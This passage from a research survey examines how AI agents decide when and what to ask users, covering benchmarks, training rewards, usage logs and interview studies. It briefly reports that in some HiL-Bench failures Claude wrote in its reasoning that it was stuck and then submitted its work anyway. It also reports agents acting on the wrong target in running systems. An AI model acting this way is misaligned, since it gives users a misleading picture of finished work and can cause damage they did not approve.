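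Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. An untrained model more than four times its size slightly lowered success in the same role. The trained clarifier's gain is modest, and the airline half of the test had only 50 tasks. But better clarification might not have helped much more. One of the agents succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions and on only 18% with complete ones, so most of its failures had other causes.

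This method rewards a question for the information it gets, not for the value of that information. That works well if the written goal contains only details that matter, but if the goal mentioned the order of the folders, a question about the order would earn a reward even if the order didn't matter. When Deng and colleagues forced the clarifier to ask more and more questions, success rose and then levelled off or fell. They think the extra conversation distracted the agent. The theory doesn't allow for a fall, because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore an answer and so never does worse by hearing it.

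*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) separates deciding whether to ask from choosing what to ask. Its training method, CIGAsk, gives the model a separate reward for each, in addition to the usual reward for a correct final answer.

The reward for how the model asks resembles the one used by Deng and colleagues. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply in the conversation. The more the reply raises that probability, the higher the reward. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" and the table has figures for two years. When the model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeats the request. When it asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the year, which leads to the right figure.

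The reward for deciding when to ask is based on labels that mark each request in the training data as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets nothing extra for answering one directly.

On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, the trained model's answers scored 0.795 out of 1 for overlap with the correct ones. The model asked a clarifying question on 87.3% of the ambiguous requests. That share fell to 17.1% when Li and colleagues removed the reward for when to ask. When they instead removed the reward for how to ask, the model still asked on 76.3% of the ambiguous requests, but the score for its answers after asking fell from 0.768 to 0.700.

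The model also asked questions about 26% of the clear requests. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so at those rates roughly three in five of the model's questions would go to users who had already been clear. The fixed penalty of 0.3 can't adjust for this, since it is the same whether a wrong guess would waste a few seconds or lose the user a folder of files.

Another approach needs no training. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) argues that an agent may have low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and that only a vague request calls for a question to the user. He therefore prompts the agent to report two numbers at every step, first its uncertainty about the request and then its confidence in the action it has chosen. An uncertainty of 0 means that the request is complete, 0.5 that the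 user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 that critical details are missing. The agent must ask the user a question whenever this uncertainty is 0.5 or higher.

Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in a shopping test and a household test, then scored five models on F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the vague tasks and few of the clear ones. In the household test, average F1 rose from 0.39 with one confidence number to 0.68 with two. In the shopping test, it rose from 0.18 to 0.46, although GPT-5.1 still asked about only a tenth of the vague tasks.

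But the agents became slightly worse at the tasks themselves, with average success across all the tests falling from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev found cases where the agent had reasoned mostly about whether the request was vague and little about what to do. The 0.5 threshold also stays the same however much harm a wrong guess could do. On the shared drive, "clear out" would presumably get the same rating whether or not the team could restore the files.

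### What the calculation takes for granted

When an agent calculates the value of a question, it can consider only the interpretations of the request that it has thought of. If it is choosing between "delete" and "archive" but the user wants the files moved to a client's server, the calculation leaves out what the user wants. A multiple-choice question may then hide the problem, because the user might pick the closer option instead of explaining.

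*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a related problem in robots that learn from human teaching. People have limited attention, so they teach some aspects of a task better than others. The robot can infer from the teaching which aspects it learned least about and ask about those. In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. The method helps with aspects that the user neglected, but the robot still has to know that those aspects exist.

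The probabilities can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues found their models' estimates reasonably accurate for guessing animals and less so for diseases, while all the agents in Matsnev's tests were overconfident about their actions. On the shared drive, an agent that was wrongly 99% sure of "delete" would value the question at only 0.5, so it would skip the question and delete the files, with a true expected score of −5. Overconfidence therefore does the most harm where asking would help most, and the calculation does not reveal the error.

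An agent is often as unsure of the stakes as it is of the request. Dong and colleagues could decide that a diagnosis was worth ten times as much as an animal, but an agent working on a real drive may not know whether a backup exists until it checks. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the team can restore deleted files. Checking first raises its expected score from 7.2 to 7.85, because it can then safely delete the files if they are recoverable and archive them if they aren't.

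The burden a question puts on the user is also hard to measure. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set how many words they are willing to read and write, and penalize only messages that exceed those limits. Neither scheme accounts for a question being a small burden while the user is watching and a much larger one once they have left the agent to work overnight.

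A question's value also depends on whether the user can answer it. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes a way for robots to choose questions that people can answer easily, which reduces wrong answers and indecision. Choosing questions by information gain works well for this, because a robot learns very little from questions that people answer almost at random. How real users respond to agents' questions needs to be tested by experiment. Some users won't yet know what they want, and Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) warn in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that methods which treat people's choices as near-optimal can fail when people are still learning their own preferences.

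Finally, most of these calculations cover only the next question. "Is there anything I should leave alone?" may be worth little by that measure if a "yes" wouldn't tell the agent which folder to avoid. The question is useful because a "yes" leads the agent to ask "Which one?", which it would otherwise have no reason to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit. Planning several questions together would avoid it, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly with each added question.

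## How well agents ask, in tests and in use

To benefit from a clarifying question, an agent has to notice that something is missing, ask for what matters, and change its work in light of the answer. In the shared drive example, an agent might not notice that "old" is unclear, might ask about the order of the folders but not about the one it must leave alone, or might learn which folder that is and empty it anyway. A single success rate doesn't distinguish these failures, so the most useful tests measure each skill separately. Their results date quickly, because most of the models tested already have successors.

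### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, built a test from 500 real software issues (reports of bugs or missing features) that human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short, vague summary, removing details such as code and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user, answering only from the full issue. When the issue didn't contain the answer, it replied that it didn't have the information.

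To test whether agents notice missing information, the researchers gave them either the full issue or the summary. An ideal agent would ask about every summary and none of the full issues. A neutral prompt let the agent ask questions if anything was unclear, while a strong prompt described asking questions as critical to success.

| Model | Summaries not asked about, neutral | Full issues asked about, neutral | Summaries not asked about, strong | Full issues asked about, strong |
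| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For most models, the stronger prompt changed how often they asked more than it improved their judgment about when to ask. Llama went from asking in roughly half of all cases to asking in nearly all of them. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it is about as good at programming as Sonnet 4. The summaries looked very different from the full issues, so this was an easy test of whether agents notice missing information. But the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for longer before asking would have been counted as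 not noticing.

These models came out in 2024 and 2025. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 on vague versions of the same issues, using a separate agent to spot gaps. This system solved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that both spotted gaps and worked on the issues. The result fits Matsnev's observation that agents sometimes think so much about whether a request is vague that they neglect the task.

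*CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods which leave the model to decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions, including Edwards and Schuster's method, which uses a separate detector. CONTRA's method generates a wide range of possible questions, then filters them. With the same underlying model, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands, another programming agent.

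An agent can also notice a problem without telling the user. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, planted ambiguities in 211 search tasks and tested models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that searched and then asked the user got past 93.4% of the ambiguous steps, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed immediately and 51.9% for those that kept searching and then guessed. The agents that searched longest may have faced the hardest steps, but long searches often turn up several plausible candidates, which is a good reason to ask.

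*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used agent set-ups on 69 kinds of task in running software systems, to see whether agents take account of the harm a wrong guess could do. When agents acted on the wrong target, it was usually because the instruction didn't make the target clear. Cues about how far the damage could spread only weakly affected what the agents did.

### Gaps that appear during the work

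In *Ambig-SWE*, the request is vague from the start. But an agent often can't tell that something is missing until it has started work. An agent asked to find the "overcrowded" schools mentioned earlier, for example, learns that no column defines the word only after it opens the database. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, from April 2026, contains 300 programming and database tasks with gaps of this kind, 3.8 per task on average.

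Its developers checked that the gaps appear during the work by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. The model found 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it had access. An interview before the work began would presumably have missed many of the same gaps, because neither side would have known to raise them.

The agent asks questions through a tool. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets a gap, the agent gets the stored answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question".

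The main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. The formula is:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either measure is low. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. If it resolved the same four gaps with five questions, it would score 80%.

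In the table, an agent passes a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% |
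| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% |

The drop in pass rates makes the agents look worse than the recall figures do because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent that finds each gap 62% of the time will find all four in a task only about 15% of the time. The developers also kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without asking. The results therefore measure how well agents ask when they must, but not how often ordinary work requires asking.

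The GPT models rarely detected a gap, so giving them a way to ask changed little. Claude sometimes detected one but continued anyway. In 45% of the failures that the developers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work.

Training can improve this behaviour. The developers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, the model also received a reward for the share of gaps it had found. Both precision and recall rose on new tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had probably learned something more general than which database terms tend to be vague.

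In longer jobs, it also matters how selectively an agent asks. For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 underspecified versions of long office, programming and tool-use tasks. On the tool-use tasks, being able to ask questions raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points each, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Sonnet in 73%.

### Asking about what matters

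*HiL-Bench* counts every planted gap as worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell important facts from unimportant ones. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An "operator", played by a person or a language model, has the missing facts, such as "vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00".

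Planning tasks suit this purpose because a solver, a program that searches for the best plan, can calculate whether each fact matters. Tang and colleagues give every plan a loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for an infeasible one, which nobody could carry out under that day's conditions. They then calculate the regret of not knowing a fact:

Regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

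Regret is the loss an agent risks even with the safest plan when it doesn't know the fact. Like the value of a question, regret is zero if the same plan is best either way, but it depends on the worst case rather than on probabilities.

A fact can be bad news without changing the best decision. Missing such a fact causes no regret, meaning that the agent loses nothing by deciding without it. In one task, a sweet factory's records have out-of-date prices for glucose syrup and maltose. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend unchanged. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, so the agent needs to know it.

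Many of the facts that matter have a "twin" that sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan. In one task with two vehicles, only the deadline for vehicle 1 changes the plan. An agent that asks about everything will learn both deadlines, while one that thinks about its plan should learn more of the facts that matter.

In November 2026, the four models' initial plans were infeasible on 58–98% of tasks when facts were missing, and on 5–28% when the agents had all the facts from the start.

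| Model | Questions per task | Initial plan infeasible | Learned facts that matter | Learned twins | Final plan infeasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

The three models that asked regularly learned only slightly more of the facts that mattered than of the twins. On 17 larger tasks, that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. The agents had their own solver, so they could have done better by testing which possible answers would change the plan. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions this way.

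The operator in these tasks answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing. This rule prevents an agent from collecting every fact with one question, but it also makes the tasks harder than real work. A real dispatcher might well mention the 10:00 deadline in reply, so the infeasibility rates probably overstate how often agents would fail with a cooperative colleague. The rule affects the comparison with twins less because it applies equally to both kinds of fact.

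The style of a question also affects what the agent learns. In *Ambig-SWE*, Llama asked general questions such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" and learned the least. Deepseek asked about code details that a user often wouldn't know. The two Claude Sonnet models read the code first, then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and learned only slightly more than Sonnet 4.

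Writing a good question may be easier than noticing the need for one. In the search tasks, Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of its questions were sound.

### Using the answers

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents make good use of answers by comparing three conditions. The agent received the full issue, the summary with no chance to ask questions, or the summary with instructions that required it to ask questions. Because the third condition made asking compulsory, the results show what an agent can gain from asking but not whether it would notice that it needed to ask.

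All six models solved significantly more issues with answers than without, up to 74% more, but significantly fewer than with the full issue. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 54%.

Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take this as a sign that models differ in how well they use what they learn. However, Haiku is also weaker at programming, and the two models did similarly well relative to their own scores when given the full issue, so the difference may have little to do with how well they use the answers.

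Qwen 3 Coder searched the code for the files that needed changing even when the user had already named them. It solved 52.4% of the issues where it got this information and 55.4% of the rest.

Asking didn't save work either. Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't. The extra steps were probably worthwhile, since it solved more issues when it could ask.

A rejected draft can partly replace questions. In Ask2Decide, the operator could reject a plan, and the agent could revise it up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its share of infeasible plans fell from 98% to 58%. The other three models started far apart and finished within two percentage points of each other. This supports the earlier argument for showing users a draft, although a bad route does no harm in this test, because no van leaves until the operator has seen the plan.

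### Questions in everyday use

Records of real work show how often agents ask when no tester has deliberately left information out of the request. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Users' interruptions also increased with complexity, but by less. On complex goals, Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

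Claude also classified the reasons, using 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
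| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were mainly about a vague request. Offering a choice of approaches may reveal a preference the user hadn't mentioned, or bother them with something they don't care about, like the order of the folders. Users most often interrupted to supply context or corrections, and Claude could presumably have asked for some of that earlier.

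Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which Anthropic suggests is because it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But harder tasks also involve more decisions, so there is more to ask about. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It also acknowledges that product features may affect how often Claude asks, such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting work.

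The records can't show whether a question was needed or prevented an error, because nobody observed what Claude would have done without the answer. They also can't show which questions Claude should have asked when it guessed wrong and the user didn't notice. Researchers could test whether questions were needed by blocking a random sample of them, making the agent proceed on its best guess, and comparing the results with cases where the user got to answer. Users would have to agree to this and be able to undo the agent's work.

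The sessions date from late 2025 and early 2026, and the great majority involve programming. Users can run and test a program, so they may catch misunderstandings sooner than they would in work on a shared drive.

### Simulated users and real ones

Records of real use don't include a correct answer to compare with, and most tests that have one don't involve real users. Simulated users are inexpensive and available for thousands of runs, but they tend to be more helpful than real people.

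Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent, and had a language model with a basic prompt play the same role. When the agent's plan was wrong, 43% of the human replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's replies. People often wrote only that the plan was wrong and left the agent to work out why.

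The effect on the plans was smaller. With human operators, 32.9% of the agent's initial plans and 7.6% of its final ones were infeasible. With the simulated operator, the figures were 48.5% and 6.1%. There were only 79 human sessions, so the difference in final plans could easily be chance. For the main experiment, Tang and colleagues used a simulated operator adjusted to match the human replies, which omitted the correcting fact 48% of the time. An unrealistically helpful user therefore can't explain the 58–98% result.

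Even the human operators had an easier job than most users. They had the missing facts in front of them, could see a check of each plan, and could ask for a hint about which fact a question concerned. A real dispatcher might have forgotten the deadline or not thought it relevant.

A larger comparison suggests that simulated users do make agents look better than they would with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people act as customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated customers gave more of their information at the start and expressed less uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. Using a more capable model to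 play the user didn't reliably make the simulation more realistic.

But simulated users can also make agents look worse than they are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted success rates by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users also represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English less well.

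No simple correction can therefore turn a score with simulated users into one with people. Comparisons between agents that face the same simulated user are safer, but the simulated user may still help some agents more than others. For example, an automated judge found fault with the quality of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of the *LHAW* runs where the model asked any, and the most common fault across all models was combining several questions into one. A simulated user will answer every part of such a question, but a busy person may answer only the first.

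### The cost of asking too much

Most of the agents in these tests asked too little, but pushing them to ask more can make them ask unnecessary questions. With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions on about 36% of the issues that were already complete, and Llama did so on about 93%. Pu and colleagues say that unnecessary questions break the user's concentration, delay the work, and make the user trust the agent less.

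Agents can adjust to how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 attempts at underspecified tasks under each of several descriptions of the user. When the prompt described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a failure, the agent asked 124 questions, and its progress score was 16.7 percentage points higher than when it couldn't ask. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the prompt described a user sitting beside the agent and waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Going from 124 to 186 questions therefore added 6.6 points, while the next 80 questions added only 2.3. Those 80 questions are worth asking only if the gain justifies the user's time, and in this test a language model played the user, so no person spent time answering.

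Too many questions may also make the answers worse. In the earlier example of deleting or archiving files, a question lost all its value once the user answered wrongly more than about 16% of the time. Someone who is bored by the tenth multiple-choice question and clicks the first option might easily be wrong that often. The simulated users in these benchmarks don't get bored, so the benchmarks may make frequent questions look more useful than they would be with people.

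Permission requests offer some indirect evidence of how users might respond to frequent clarifying questions. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes the increase to growing trust, and experienced users still monitored the agent, interrupting in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. But some of them may have grown tired of approving actions. If clarifying questions became as frequent as permission requests, users might start to dismiss those too.

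An agent can reduce these problems while still asking useful questions. It can look for the answer first, as the Claude Sonnet models did when they read the code before asking. It can also keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the reply. An agent unsure about one folder on the shared drive could ask about it, then sort the others and leave that one alone until the user responds.

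## Interviews that help users work out what they want

An elicitation interview is meant to uncover gaps in a request that neither the user nor the agent has noticed. "Delete or archive?" is a good clarifying question because the agent has thought of both readings and the user can pick one. But if a designer on the team still borrows from the rejected drafts on the shared drive, and neither the agent nor the user has thought of this, the agent has no readings to offer.

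### Wishes the user hasn't formed yet

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes this situation formally. It treats intent as a set of requirements that grows during a conversation. The user can add refinements they hadn't thought of if the conversation brings them up. In the paper's example, a user knows they want a pet but hasn't yet thought of a cat. If the assistant asks "What type of pet?", the user can't answer, and the conversation makes no progress. If the assistant mentions a cat, the user may recognise it as what they wanted.

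The question "Which files matter to you?" has the same weakness as the question about the pet. An agent could instead ask, "There's a folder of drafts that the client rejected. Would anyone miss it?", which gives the user something to react to.

Librarians have long worked this way. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the "reference interview", in which a librarian treats a reader's first request as provisional and asks further questions to find out what the reader needs. Software analysts interview clients for similar reasons. One difficulty, according to *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025), is that experts can become less aware of how they do something as they get better at it.

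### Why answering can be easier than writing

People often find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state a rule. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked participants what makes a string of text look like an email address. One wrote that it should end with ".com or co.uk". An agent following that rule would have rejected "user@domain.edu", which the participant later accepted. The participant presumably already had a broader idea of an email address but wrote down the endings that came to mind.

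Unusual cases can also reveal standards that typical cases don't. Popowski and colleagues had people describe a social media feed they wanted. They argue that people tend to plan for the best case, and overrate how well they understand something until they have to explain it step by step. After an interview, participants were glad that their feeds left out "flag burning", "self-promotions" and "a dog being sick".

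Finally, an interviewer can use each answer to choose the next question, so it can follow up surprising answers in a way that a fixed list of questions can't. The system in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) uses two agents to explore a person's taste in images. One analyses the latest answer, forms hypotheses about what the person likes and lists points to explore. The other uses these notes to write the next question.

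### The first direct comparison with written prompts

Li and colleagues call their approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Their experiment had 388 participants, most recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for research studies. Each participant dealt with one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

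Some participants had up to five minutes to write a paragraph explaining their preferences in as much detail as possible. Others spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, which used one of three styles:

- Edge cases to judge, such as whether a particular odd-looking address should count as valid.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- Open-ended questions, such as which hobbies the participant enjoys and why.

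For the article topic, two further groups labelled existing articles as interesting or not.

Everyone then gave yes-or-no judgments on a set of new cases. GPT-4 used each participant's paragraph or transcript to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each case. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues compared these scores with GPT-4's scores when it had no information about the participant. They measured the improvement at the end of the five minutes and also calculated a time-weighted version that gives more credit for useful information gathered early.

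Interviewing beat written prompts in 6 of 10 settings on the final measure and in 7 of 10 on the time-weighted measure. Li and colleagues don't list the ten settings, and three styles on three topics would make only nine. Six wins out of ten is about what chance would produce if the methods were equally good. The yes-or-no questions give better evidence for interviewing, because they beat written prompts on all three topics.

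Some of these differences were not statistically significant. For email addresses, only the edge cases did significantly better than no information. Li and colleagues found significant advantages over the other methods for articles and email addresses, but not for the loaf of bread. Each group had only 19 to 31 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated the interviews as no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so. They found judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions easiest. Interviews may therefore be worthwhile even when they are no more accurate than a prompt, especially for people who find writing hard.

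Participants also overestimated how fully their prompts covered their preferences. On the article topic, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the loaf of bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. A user who feels sure that one careful message says everything may therefore be wrong, and won't discover this by rereading it.

In the experiment, a 2023 version of GPT-4 asked the questions and made the predictions. Newer models can probably ask better questions, but they can also get more from a written paragraph, so the advantage may have grown or shrunk. The experiment also tested only predictions of simple judgments, and no agent acted on those predictions.

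### Is it the interview or the reminders?

An interview reminds people of topics they forgot to mention, but good written instructions could do that too. Popowski and colleagues compared the two with 400 people. Everyone first described a social media feed in their own words. Half then had an interview with a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other half got written instructions to consider much the same things and described the feed again. Each participant rated the top 20 posts from each of their two feeds, without being told which was which.

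| Second description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the original feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| After written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in their original feeds, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. The written instructions did not significantly change feed preferences or ratings of posts. Many people in the written-instructions group barely changed their description, and one reported feeling "afraid that I was getting it wrong somehow".

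The interview took longer than the written exercise but was no more mentally demanding, and people found it slightly less frustrating. Some complained about waiting for the model's next question.

Part of the interview's advantage may come from how the results were written up. A language model turned each interview into a long specification with graded examples of good and bad posts, while the people who gave written instructions wrote the text themselves. Having the same model write up their instructions would have shown how much the write-up mattered.

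The interview also had drawbacks that don't show up in the averages. Some people found their new feed "extremely repetitive". One had asked for Star Wars posts both times but got fewer of them after the interview, because the extra preferences diluted the main one. People who are asked about tone, length and humour will give an answer about each, even if they barely care. Popowski and colleagues anticipated this and had people rate each answer as mildly preferred, preferred or essential, but the ratings didn't fully solve the problem.

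### Interviews about software

Much of the recent work on AI interviewers comes from software development, where analysts interview clients before anyone writes code. In *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), GPT-4o conducted 33 interviews with people, mostly computer science students, who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. Each participant read a description of the business and the software it needed. The researchers had drawn up a list of 8 or 12 requirements from that description.

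The better of two versions of the AI interviewer had instructions only three sentences long. Judging by the summary of each interview, it fully elicited 60.9% of the requirements and partly elicited another 12.8%. Reviewers found about as many common interviewing mistakes as in earlier interviews by trained students. About half of the interviewer's questions depended on the previous answers.

These participants had just read what they wanted on a sheet of paper, so the test measured how well an interviewer can extract wishes people already have, not whether an interview helps them discover new ones. The test also had no group that wrote a single prompt, and participants with the sheet could presumably have copied most of the requirements into one.

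In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied requirements missing from a client's first request. They built an interviewer called OntoAgent and tested it on 101 requests for websites. A simulated user held each website's hidden requirements, and the main measure was the share of them that the interviewer uncovered.

OntoAgent works from a map of things that websites often need. The top level covers three broad aspects: interaction, content and style. Interaction includes functions such as search, and search includes details such as sorting rules. A language model builds the lower levels from descriptions of other websites. After each reply in the interview, OntoAgent ranks the unexplored details by how relevant they seem. If the user says the site needs no login, OntoAgent drops every question about logging in.

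| Interviewer | All hidden requirements | Interaction | Content | Style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 without guidance | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| LLMREI's short instruction | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| List of interviewing mistakes to avoid | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

Most of OntoAgent's lead over the list of mistakes, which builds on work by Shen and colleagues, came from questions about style. On content, the list did about as well. The other interviewers rarely asked how the website should look, although a client would surely notice the result. Adding the map alone, without ranking or pruning, raised GPT-5.1 from 13% to 41%. Reminding an interviewer of what people in a similar position tend to forget therefore seems to help a lot.

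The map and the test came from separate parts of the same collection of website descriptions, so the map probably suited the test better than it would suit an unusual project. In a follow-up, six people rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the next best interviewer. An agent that clears shared drives could use a similar map covering backups, ownership, retention rules and shared links.

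### When asking doesn't help

Questions can also make an agent's understanding worse. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested small open models on five kinds of planning puzzle, such as stacking blocks in a given order. The model knew some of the human's goals and had to work out the rest from the plan the human expected it to follow. That plan was based on false beliefs about the starting position, and some of its steps might have been impossible.

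None of the models asked questions on their own, but their instructions were to name the goals, which did little to encourage questions. The researchers then told the models to ask questions, and another language model with access to the goals answered on the human's behalf.

With one wording of the prompt, Gemma's share of completely correct answers on the block puzzles rose from 13% to 42%. But Qwen's share fell on four of the five kinds of puzzle, including from 52% to 37% on puzzles about planetary rovers. With another wording, Qwen improved on three of the five. The share of answers containing invented goals also rose after the models asked questions, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

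The simulated human caused some of this trouble by sometimes giving false information and at other times listing the goals outright, which left the model little to work out. Each model also asked all its questions at once, so it couldn't follow up on a confusing answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about batched questions than about interviews, although an agent that sends a user six questions in one message does much the same thing.

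Even a long interview can fail if it covers the wrong subject. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked about ten broad psychological areas and based follow-up questions on their answers. Participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted their answers with 40.0% accuracy from the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer was right 40.7% of the time.

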